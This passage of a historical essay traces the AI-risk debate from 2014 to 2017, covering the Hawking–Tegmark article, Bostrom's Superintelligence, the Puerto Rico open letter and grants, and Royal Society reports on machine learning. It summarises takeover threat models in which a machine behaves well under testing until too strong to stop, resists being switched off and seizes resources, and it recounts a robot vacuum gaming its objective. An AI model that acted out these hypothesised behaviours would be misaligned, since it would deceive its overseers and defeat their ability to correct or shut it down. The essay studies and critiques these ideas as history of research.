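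The *New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned the article down. In April Tegmark posted it on his *Huffington Post* blog as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), using the new Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* as a news hook. Arianna Huffington moved it to the top of the front page. *The Independent* printed a version in Britain on 1 May.

The four authors began with recent progress, such as self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They then described the effects they expected from AI, starting with autonomous weapons, followed by economic upheaval and eventually machines that improve their own design, as Good had proposed. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They argued that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the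 long-term impact "on whether it can be controlled at all". They also argued that people would prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, but were doing little to prepare for AI.

The article explained why machines might become very capable and asserted that control might fail, but it did not explain why a machine would pursue goals its makers did not want, which is central to the warning. Anyone who knew the subject only from films would probably have assumed that the machines would be malicious.

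They also complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on these questions. The four were the centres at Cambridge and Oxford, Tegmark's new institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. *The Independent* listed the authors' professorships and prizes but did not mention that Tegmark had co-founded one of the institutes, or that he, Hawking and Russell all advised the Cambridge centre, CSER. CSER's own notice of the article, *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, introduced them as its advisers.

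Most of the coverage was about Hawking. *The Independent* put his name first in its headline, and so did Gizmodo's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*. On his blog that May, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) bet that Tegmark had started and written the article, because it closely resembled an earlier text of Tegmark's. According to Tegmark's later account, the idea was Wilczek's, but Tegmark recruited the other two authors. He wanted Hawking's fame to draw attention to the article. In December Hawking went further on his own, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Tegmark disliked the way newspapers illustrated such remarks with armed robots, because he thought the danger lay in AI's competence, not in evil or robots.

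### Stuart Russell and the moonshine story

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, was the only one of the four who worked on AI. He and Peter Norvig had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which much of the field had learned the subject. Tegmark recalls that AI researchers with private concerns often kept quiet for fear of looking like "alarmist technophobes". Russell made it safer for them to speak, because critics could not credibly claim that he didn't understand how AI worked.

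Russell also stated the problem in the field's own terms. The textbook describes AI as the design of rational agents, systems that choose whatever actions best achieve a given objective. In November 2014, replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, he pointed out that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly. One of those others may be something people care about. This restates Wiener's bottle factory example as a property of optimisation, and it fills the gap in the newspaper article's argument without assuming malice.

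In the same reply Russell told a story about nuclear physics that he later used often. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within twenty-four hours Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Russell concluded that the insight that makes something possible can come within hours of an expert declaring it impossible.

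The story shows that expert disbelief is not proof, but it has serious limits as a guide to AI. Szilard had a specific mechanism that other physicists could test, and nobody in 2014 had an equivalent for superintelligence. Even so, five years passed before anyone discovered that uranium could sustain it, and nine before the first reactor ran. The example is also hand-picked. Tegmark tells the same story but also mentions the fusion power stations and flying cars that never arrived, and AI's own founders had been too optimistic in their predictions. If the leading authority in a field can be so badly wrong, that is also a reason for caution about relying on Russell's authority.

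### What *Superintelligence* argued

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. In his 2002 paper, badly programmed superintelligence had taken up one paragraph, in fourth place. Now it had a whole book, which became a *New York Times* best-seller. The main argument goes like this:

1. Machines will probably reach human-level ability at some point, whether through programming, by copying the structure of the brain, or by some other route.
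2. The step from there to superintelligence could be fast. Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction: the effort and skill going into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work itself, the top of the fraction grows with its own intelligence.
3. The first system to get far enough ahead could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and no rival would be left to check it.
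4. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis.
5. Very different goals call for the same means. A machine that wants to make paper clips and one that wants to prove theorems both do better if they stay switched on, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. People are in the way, and human bodies contain usable atoms.
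6. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a clever machine with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop. People therefore have to solve the problem of control before they build it.

Much depends on the second step. If recalcitrance stays constant, a machine whose contribution is proportional to its intelligence improves exponentially. If each improvement makes the next one harder in the same proportion, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, and slow improvement would leave time for rivals to catch up. The fourth step is more secure, but it shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, and engineers do not pick goals at random. Bostrom answered that the goals people actually want are very hard to write down, while a crude substitute is easy to write down but disastrous when a superintelligence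 pursues it.

Little of this was new. Khatchadourian judged that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom's contribution was to "impose the rigors of analytic philosophy" on ideas from the margins of academic thought. Bostrom named and defined each claim and separated it from related ones, so a reader who rejected the fast takeoff still had to deal with the orthogonality thesis. Some members of the 2009 panel had asked for roughly this when they wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Readers could also now take up the argument without joining a movement or caring about living forever.

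### How reviewers received the book

The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit treated the book as important, and admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. Many prominent AI researchers considered its basic views implausible or a distraction. Lanier told Khatchadourian that the quarrel was "really about religion".

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Bostrom's old allies. In 2015 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which transhumanists had founded, published a reading by the sociologist Steve Fuller, who found the book "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller complained that Bostrom treated risk purely as a threat, when societies have often used disruption to remake themselves, as Americans did with Cold War technology. He also objected to the absence of cyborgs, because he expected people and machines to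 merge, while Bostrom drew a sharp line between them. This second objection is fair, since no separate machine takes over in the future Fuller describes. His argument about disruption is weaker, because people can adapt to a catastrophe only if some of them survive it, and Bostrom's scenario leaves no survivors.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo accepted that superintelligence might be near, but argued in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that the literature treated a political problem as a technical one. He imagined that engineers had already solved the problem of giving machines the right goals, and that companies then competed in barely regulated markets. The companies that keep the most of their earnings grow fastest, so competition favours paying as little as possible to workers, to governments and eventually even to shareholders. Bostrom had suggested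 that even a tiny share of an astronomically rich economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that this fails if food stays scarce and its price rises with everything else. His scenario assumes very weak government, but it does show that machines could do exactly what their owners ask and still ruin most people.

### Whether the famous names knew about AI

Galanos (2018), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, called the famous commentators "expanding experts", people with undoubted standing in one field who were speaking about another. He wrote that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable". He traced the influence of their statements on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States between 2014 and 2018, and found an overall absence of AI experts from the debate. His description fits Hawking and Musk better than Russell, who wrote a textbook on AI, but Russell was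 only one expert in the field.

The warning consists of several claims, and different people are qualified to judge them. Physicists can judge whether physics permits a machine more intelligent than a person, but a yes implies little, since physics permits many things that nobody will ever build. Philosophers can check whether Bostrom's conclusions follow from his premises. How soon such machines might arrive is a question for AI researchers, and a Nobel Prize for work on quarks doesn't qualify anyone to answer it. In 2014 nobody, including AI researchers, had much experience relevant to whether a future machine would acquire dangerous goals. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) mentioned Hawking and Musk in its first sentence but relied instead on a survey of leading AI scientists.

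The famous people who gave warnings were also less independent of one another than they looked. Tallinn had funded the Cambridge centre, the Oxford institute and Tegmark's institute, and by his own estimate had given "a couple of million dollars" to eight research groups. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Musk all advised the Cambridge centre. Scientific American traced the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates to Tegmark's initiative, but this overstates Tegmark's influence on Musk. On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Tegmark says this tweet prompted him to contact Musk.

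## The Puerto Rico conference and open letter of January 2015

Five months after that tweet, Musk attended the first conference of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The people who had spent years giving the warning met leading AI researchers there, including several who had sat on the AAAI panel. An open letter followed within a week, and Musk gave $10 million a few days later.

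### A closed meeting

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-member scientific committee. Its members included both chairs of the 2009 panel, Horvitz and Selman, along with Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought a year earlier. Tallinn alone paid for the conference, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and the Cambridge centre he had co-founded helped organise it.

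The organisers wanted researchers to speak candidly, so they invited no journalists and promised that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling the press, and afterwards they would not provide a complete list of attendees. The institute later published a group photograph with names, and many speakers let it post their slides.

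The Future of Life Institute counted 79 participants, and its booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 entries. About twenty participants belonged to the four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors had named in 2014, and at least eleven worked for Google, including DeepMind. The others included nearly twenty university researchers in AI, along with economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge, who had not been on the 2009 panel, came. So did Wallach, who had complained that the panel included nobody from machine ethics, and Hibbard, who had thought the panel too calm. Horvitz and Norvig appear in neither the booklet nor the photograph, so they probably did not attend.

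The programme had five sessions of about three hours each, with long breaks for discussion on the beach. After a general overview, one session covered the economy, one covered law and ethics, and one covered how and when people might create human-level AI, which does most intellectual tasks about as well as people do. The organisers asked speakers in that session to leave the questions of whether such machines would have goals, and what would happen next, for Sunday afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the Sunday session, called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", followed by a panel of Yudkowsky, Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and the roboticist Murray Shanahan.

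### Selman's account of the change in mood

Selman explained what had happened since 2009, and headed one of his first slides "Change in Perception". Five years after the panel, he wrote, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically".

His main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades researchers had developed methods of planning, reasoning and search that assumed somebody would give the machine a description of its surroundings. A program could work out how to fetch a cup from a table, but it could not find the cup in a camera picture. Even Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, had in Selman's view driven around "blind". Once a machine could produce the description itself, researchers could use fifty years of older methods in the real world, which is why one advance seemed to speed up so much of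 the field at once.

The advance came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer consists of simple units that multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add them up and pass on a result. To train a network to recognise cats, researchers show it a labelled picture, measure how far its answer is from the right one, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the early layers typically respond to edges and the later ones to shapes such as ears. Researchers don't write a rule for what a cat looks like, and nobody can explain in much detail why the network gives a particular answer. Wiener had noticed the same thing about a checkers program with a handful of weights, far fewer than the millions in the new networks.

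Selman dated the core ideas to the mid-1980s, but researchers had since had several orders of magnitude too little computing power and data to make them work. He took their eventual success as support for Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", that AI had stagnated because it lacked computing power. The hypothesis had looked doubtful in 2005 but looked much better by 2015. Selman also mentioned the large amounts of human knowledge that companies could collect from crowds online, and unprecedented investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu.

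He admitted that the field had not predicted any of this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before they worked. This weakened the only reason the 2009 chairs had come close to giving for their calm, that progress was slow. Researchers who fail to foresee the largest advance in their own field five years ahead can't speak with much authority about the next fifty years. Their failure is also a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that superintelligence is near. Selman listed serious gaps in what machines could do. A person told that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows that "it" means the table. Machines in 2015 usually did not, and nobody knew how long it would take to give them that kind of common sense.

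Selman wrote that more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He suggested building safeguards into AI systems, either by proving in advance that a system would stay within certain limits or by adding a separate program to monitor it while it ran. He presented both as interesting research opportunities, and the open letter took much the same approach.

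### The open letter

More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is four paragraphs long. The signatories cited recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving cars. They wrote that even small improvements were now worth a lot of money and so attracted more research, and that AI might help to end disease and poverty. They observed that the field had so far mostly worked on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

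The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "danger" or "risk". The nearest thing to a warning is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls". The signatories cited the AAAI panel as an earlier example of concern for the effects of AI, but did not mention that the panel had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

At least eight of the panel's twenty-five members signed: Horvitz, Selman, Tom Mitchell, Oren Etzioni, David Parkes, Margaret Boden, Alan Mackworth and Tom Dietterich, who had since become president of AAAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, signed too, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Rees. By the end of the year the institute had more than 8,600 signatures. The total is a poor measure of support within the field, because students, filmmakers and futurists also signed, but the first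 few dozen names included much of the field's leadership.

AAAI printed the letter in the Winter 2015 issue of its *AI Magazine*, where *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) appears under "Letters to the Editor". Dietterich had signed as an individual, as had Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. The association therefore hosted the letter, as it had hosted the panel's report, but did not adopt it.

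### Where loss of control comes in

A longer document accompanied the letter under the same title. Its authors, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, put the short-term topics first. They wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take, and lawyers to decide who should pay when a self-driving car crashes. For computer scientists they listed four problems:

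- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- Security: keeping intruders from manipulating it.
- Control: letting people correct a system after it has started running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Verifying an AI system means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world. It can also do harm if ψ is the wrong requirement, which is a problem of validity. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement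 is wrong in the same way as in Wiener's bottle factory. Mathematicians cannot prove that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

The long-term part covers superintelligence. Russell and his co-authors claimed only that the chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks was "non-negligible", and compared research on the problem to home insurance. They reused Russell's story about Rutherford to argue that few people could confidently call the chance negligible. Like Price's seat belt comparison, the insurance comparison doesn't indicate whether the chance is one in three or one in a thousand.

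"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the open letter, discusses loss of control last, just before its conclusion. It restates in engineering terms Bostrom's points about machines that try to stay switched on and acquire resources. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist being switched off or given a different task. The paper cites earlier work that Yudkowsky co-wrote and says that research on how to build such a system appears feasible.

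On the intelligence explosion, the authors quoted the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism". They replaced the rest of the sentence with an ellipsis, omitting that the chairs had extended this scepticism to the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The agenda mentions a threat to humanity only once, in a quotation from the description of Horvitz's long-running study at Stanford, which raises the possibility as a question. Even so, some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label the authors said they "vigorously contest".

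### Musk's gift and the grants

Musk announced his $10 million in funding on 15 January. He said in a statement that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In a video released at the same time, he was much gloomier and spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Most of the money was for technical research, according to *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

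Applications opened on 22 January. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million between them, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 winners. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had just made AI risk one of its priorities, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise miss out. The institute put the total at $7.1 million in its annual report and at $6.5 million in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, while the amounts in its published list of grants add up to $6.7 million. The largest were:

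| Lead recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Giving machines the right values | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety and ethical limits in group decisions | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when an AI system is failing | $255,160 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Reliable reasoning about probabilities | $250,000 |
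| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |

Bostrom's institute shared its grant with the Cambridge centre. That grant and two awards to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all to members of the older circle, made up just over a quarter of the money. Most of the other grants went to university researchers for work they could have described without mentioning superintelligence. Dietterich, for instance, wanted learning systems to recognize situations their designers had not anticipated, then act cautiously and ask a person for help. Michael Wellman studied threats to the financial system, and Manuela Veloso worked on robots that explain their decisions. Only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence", although a few other projects dealt with it.

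Fourteen of the lead recipients had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Five had sat on the 2009 panel: Dietterich, Parkes, Selman, Veloso and Wellman. Selman's grant, $24,950, was the second smallest. The network was partly funding its own members, but Open Philanthropy, which saw all the proposals and the reviewers' reports, thought the reviewers had judged on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups.

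Deep learning, which had done most to change the mood, received little of the money. Only one funded project's title mentions a deep network. Open Philanthropy suspected that the application process partly explained this. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several strong groups at leading universities withdrew, perhaps because so small a sum did not justify the work of applying.

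### Whether the signatories accepted the warning

Tegmark wrote in the annual report that 2015 was the year the "beneficial AI movement" went mainstream. Newspapers went further and reported that scientists had issued a warning. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed a machine takeover as science fiction in an essay replying to headlines such as "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence."

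Selman, who had helped write the letter, gave Popular Science almost the opposite account of it. He said it was meant to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a lender's software breaking privacy law by looking too deeply into an applicant's data. He said of superintelligence taking over, "it's not that big of a worry for us", and thought that question was a job for "a few people". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about little besides superintelligence taking over.

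In the same interview, Selman gave the kind of reason for doubting an intelligence explosion that the 2009 report lacked. In many problems the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a huge increase in computing power lets a machine handle only a slightly larger problem. If improving an AI system is such a problem, a machine that tries to redesign itself will soon make slower progress. This is a serious argument, but people face the same limits, and a machine can be far better than people at a hard problem without solving it perfectly.

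Other signatories were blunter. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), Bengio worried that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. Dileep George, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, said researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality. Both had signed the letter two months earlier, so a signature did not mean that a person accepted the warning. A sceptic could sign without giving anything up, since nobody wants AI that fails to do what people want, and the letter called for more research in the signatories' own field. The Cambridge organisers also made signing easy by assuring readers, in a post for CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the university, that human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries".

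Yet the researchers knew which institute was behind the letter. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), a notice about two signatories on its staff, described the institute as a volunteer group trying to lessen existential risks. The 2009 panel had treated loss of control chiefly as a fear for experts to calm, but both of its chairs signed the 2015 letter, whose attachment listed machines that resist being switched off as a subject for research. AAAI's own magazine printed the letter and attachment together. Researchers who had kept quiet for fear of looking like cranks could now cite the letter and apply for a grant. The researchers had accepted loss of control as a legitimate research topic, but not necessarily as a likely outcome.

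Some of them later endorsed a stronger warning. The Center for AI Safety lists Selman, Wellman and a third grant recipient, Vincent Conitzer, among the signatories of its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, along with McAllester from the 2009 panel.

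## The Royal Society and machine learning, 2015 to 2018

Four months after the Puerto Rico letter, the Royal Society invited Bostrom to speak at a conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Society, which Rees had led until 2010, then spent a year and a half preparing its own advice on machine learning. Its recommendations, published in 2017, left out the warning that AI could end humanity, which it had given a platform in 2015.

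### A conference for industry

The conference took place on 22 May 2015 and opened a series called "Breakthrough Science and Technologies: Transforming our Future". Its purpose was largely commercial. The Royal Society's web page for the event, *Machine learning* (2015), described the series as part of the Society's effort to "reintegrate science and industry". Hermann Hauser, a technology investor, and Robert Ghanea-Hercock, a researcher at the telecoms company BT, organised it. More than 150 people came from industry, universities, government and the media, so journalists could report what they heard, which the organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting had not allowed.

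Most of the thirteen speakers described methods, computer chips or products. Andrew Davison explained how a robot vacuum cleaner maps a room while working out its own position, and Miranda Mowbray explained how to spot malicious software from the odd web addresses it tries to contact. Bostrom sat on a panel about longer-term social and economic effects with Malcolm Grant, the chair of NHS England, who talked about diagnosing disease, and Nick Jennings, a government adviser on national security, who talked about how people and computers could make decisions together.

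Another speaker, Demis Hassabis, shared Bostrom's hope for machines with general abilities. Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind who had served on the Puerto Rico committee, said his company meant to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. DeepMind's programs had learned to play 1980s Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and they did better than professional players at many of them. Hassabis said the next problem was transfer, or applying what a system has learned in one setting to a different one. People do this easily, but nobody knew how to make a machine do it well.

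### What Bostrom said

Khatchadourian, who was in the hall, wrote that the gulf between transhumanists and scientists was "slowly shrinking", citing the researchers who had applied for Musk's money instead of mocking him. Bostrom was still a transhumanist, and was wearing an ankle band with the contact details of Alcor, the Arizona facility that will freeze his body when he dies.

Bostrom began by assuring the AI researchers in the audience that he was no Luddite, and that it "would be tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. According to Khatchadourian, he "avoided talk of existential risk" but pressed them to consider the danger of building an AI without attending to its ethical design. A man in the audience objected that people can't control even basic computer worms. He said future AI would be spread across many machines, and people would work with it, or for it,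 without necessarily containing it. Bostrom replied that he was "a little frustrated" because some people thought control was hopeless and others thought it would take care of itself, and both views excused them from doing anything now.

That is a fair complaint about the two attitudes, but it does not answer the objection. If advanced AI spreads across many owners and machines, as a worm does, then research on designing one safe system may not help much.

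The columnist Wendy Grossman (2015), in *The end*, joked that the speakers had announced the end of one thing after another, including the processors and programming of the time. In her account, Bostrom added the end of the Royal Society, presumably because machines might become better than people at science, and "quite possibly the end of humanity". Grossman called this "terminator theory" and found it out of step with an optimistic meeting. She wrote that Bostrom was the only speaker who seemed worried that superintelligent machines might prefer to run things to suit themselves.

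According to both Grossman and the Society's web page, Bostrom raised the existential risk, which contradicts Khatchadourian's account. Perhaps Bostrom briefly described the outcome without using that phrase, and listeners who knew his book inferred the rest. He evidently softened the message for this audience, but at least one listener still thought he sounded like the odd one out.

The Society published its official account that December as *Machine learning*, an eighteen-page conference report. In the foreword, Hauser and Ghanea-Hercock acknowledged a "heated public debate" about future AI, but thought it important to focus on the economic benefits as well. Bostrom's views take up part of one page, including his poll of AI experts, half of whom thought human-level machine intelligence could arrive by 2050, and his remark that such intelligence is "the last invention we'd ever need to make".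 This is Good's line from 1965 without his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to control. *Machine learning* also includes Bostrom's call for research on the "control problem", but does not explain what the problem is or what would happen if nobody solved it.

The report's closing summary is much blunter. Its questions for the longer term include how to "avoid the existential threats posed by an artificial 'superintelligence' motivated towards non-human goals". The wording presupposes that the threats exist, and it could be quoted as the view of Britain's national academy. But the introduction carries a disclaimer that comments and recommendations reflect the opinions of the speakers and "not necessarily that of the Royal Society", so the Society gave the warning a platform without endorsing it.

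### What Hinton said

Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the open letter in January, gave the keynote. A day earlier, in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), he had predicted that computers would have "common sense" within a decade. At the conference he described "thought vectors", lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence, and said they would quickly improve how well machines understand documents. He said available resources were still "a few orders of magnitude" short of what human-level understanding would require.

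As the meeting broke up, Khatchadourian found Hinton talking to Bostrom. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was in "the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists go ahead with what is "technically sweet" and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

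Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but that otherwise less intelligent things have no "good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

So Hinton accepted the part of the argument that most AI researchers disputed, that people could not control a machine more intelligent than themselves. He was calm because he thought such a machine was a long way off. He later changed his mind about that, and told a conference covered by MIT Sloan that AI was a relatively imminent "existential threat". The Society's report includes none of his conversation with Bostrom, and the quotation from Hinton that it highlights is a complaint about how governments fund research. Readers of the report could not have learned from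 it how pessimistic the day's most eminent speaker was about control, and the same had been true of McAllester and the official record of the AAAI panel.

### The working group and its ten-year horizon

In November 2015, a month before the conference report came out, the Society launched a policy project on machine learning. Peter Donnelly, an Oxford statistician, chaired a working group of fourteen, which did not include Bostrom. Its members included Hauser, Hassabis, Jennings and the Cambridge researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, who had all organised or spoken at the conference, and Margaret Boden, who had sat on the AAAI panel and signed the open letter.

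The group's report, the Royal Society's *Machine learning*, appeared in April 2017. Four outside experts reviewed it and the Society's Council approved it, so it was the Society's own advice rather than a record of what visitors had said. Its main message, as summarised in Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), was that Britain needed to manage the technology carefully over the next ten years so that everyone shared in the gains.

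The project covered the potential of machine learning over the next five to ten years and the barriers to realising it. Even in Bostrom's poll, most experts did not expect human-level machines before the late 2020s, so a group that kept to its remit had little reason to discuss them.

The working group described machine learning as "narrow AI", meaning that each system learns one function from one set of data. It dealt with human-level AI in a short paragraph, noting that the idea gets a lot of media attention, is "still some time from being delivered" and has no clear date. Unlike the AAAI panel, the group explained what machines lacked. Many systems needed huge numbers of examples that people had labelled by hand. They had no common sense, so when they failed they could fail badly. They could not easily carry an idea from one problem to another, and they had little understanding of what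 people intend. These limits were good reasons to think that no system in 2017 was close to human ability, but they were little evidence of what systems could do by 2040.

The working group also discussed AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that in March 2016 won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Go has far too many possible moves for a computer to search them all. DeepMind's researchers trained a neural network on 30 million moves from human games, then had the program play thousands of games against itself. Some of its decisive moves had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player, and experts found them beautiful. The group presented AlphaGo as the latest in a series of game-playing programs that began with Samuel's checkers program. The group's history of the field does not mention what Wiener concluded from the checkers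 program, that people may lose the ability to follow and correct a machine they have built, although AlphaGo was a much better example of this.

### What the public worried about

In 2016 the Society and the polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed just under 1,000 people and held discussions in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford, some lasting two days. The Royal Society's *Machine learning*, a summary of the results, reports that only 9 per cent of those surveyed recognised the term "machine learning", though 76 per cent had heard of computers that answer spoken questions. The participants' concerns fell into four groups, none of them about extinction or superintelligence: accidents, such as driverless car crashes; machines replacing people or making them too dependent; services becoming impersonal; and software narrowing people's choices.

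This is weak evidence that the public did not care about the larger risk. The organisers built the discussions around case studies in fields such as health, marketing and policing, and people tend to talk about the examples they have just been shown. But participants kept bringing up job losses unprompted, so they could go beyond the case studies when something bothered them enough.

### The advice on governance

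The Society concluded that it was "not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se". The working group gave three reasons. Machine-learning algorithms are just computer programs, and regulating every use of computer programming would be odd and intrusive. Most uses are uncontroversial, such as recommending products to shoppers or saving energy in warehouses. The difficult questions differ so much from one field to another that the existing regulators of medicine, transport and finance are better placed to answer them. The group did want a new framework for governing data.

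These three reasons are sensible only if every system is narrow. A medical regulator can judge a program that reads X-rays, but no regulator of a single field would be responsible for a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Loss of control would also be a fault in the system itself, wherever its owner used it. The group did not say that its advice would need revising if machines became more general.

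### Section 6.8, "Security and control"

Section 6.8 of the 2017 report, "Security and control", is the obvious place to look for a warning that AI could end humanity. It opens with how to protect machine-learning systems from cyber-attack. The working group worried about phones and household appliances that collect data and communicate with one another, and about what might happen if a malicious user or a virus took control of a large, connected part of people's surroundings. It recommended research on network security and on better ways of checking users' identities, and referred readers to the Society's earlier report on cybersecurity.

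Two sentences at the end of the section go further. In one, the group asked for research to keep systems "under control of the rightful user", which is still mainly about intruders. In the other, it suggested that research on safety and control could address the "unintended consequences" of machine learning and how to design systems to avoid them. This second sentence is the closest the section comes to Bostrom's control problem. The section does not discuss machines that are more capable than their operators or that resist correction, although the research agenda attached to the Puerto Rico letter had discussed security and control as separate problems. The Society shortened "security and control" to "security" in its list of recommended research topics.

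Smaller versions of the control problem appear elsewhere in the report. The working group described a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk because such patients had survived more often in the past, but they had done so because doctors treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on the program would have given them less care, and some might have died.

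The group also imagined a company that promotes stories that make people angry because its software has learned that angry people buy more of a certain product. The problem is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, except that the result is angry readers rather than unsold bottles. The Society, like the AAAI panel before it, accepted that machines can do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, but it did not ask what would happen if the machine were much more capable.

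The Royal Society's working group had only asked for research that might help to keep humans in control of AI. IBTimes UK gave its readers a more reassuring version, presenting the report as an "antidote to fear mongering" about AI and listing "humans will always be in control" among its key points.

### The Washington forum and the report on stories about AI

While the working group was finishing its work, the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a joint forum in Washington on 31 January and 1 February 2017. Donnelly chaired it with the American computer scientist Michael Kearns. More than 60 people attended and over 500 watched online. The programme in the National Academy's *The Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2018) lists sixteen talks, on subjects such as self-driving cars, privacy and the use of algorithms to predict which offenders will reoffend. No title mentions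 superintelligence or long-term control, though speakers may have discussed them. The National Academy's summary covers biased data and the automation of life-and-death decisions, and ends with a disclaimer that it does not reflect the views of either academy.

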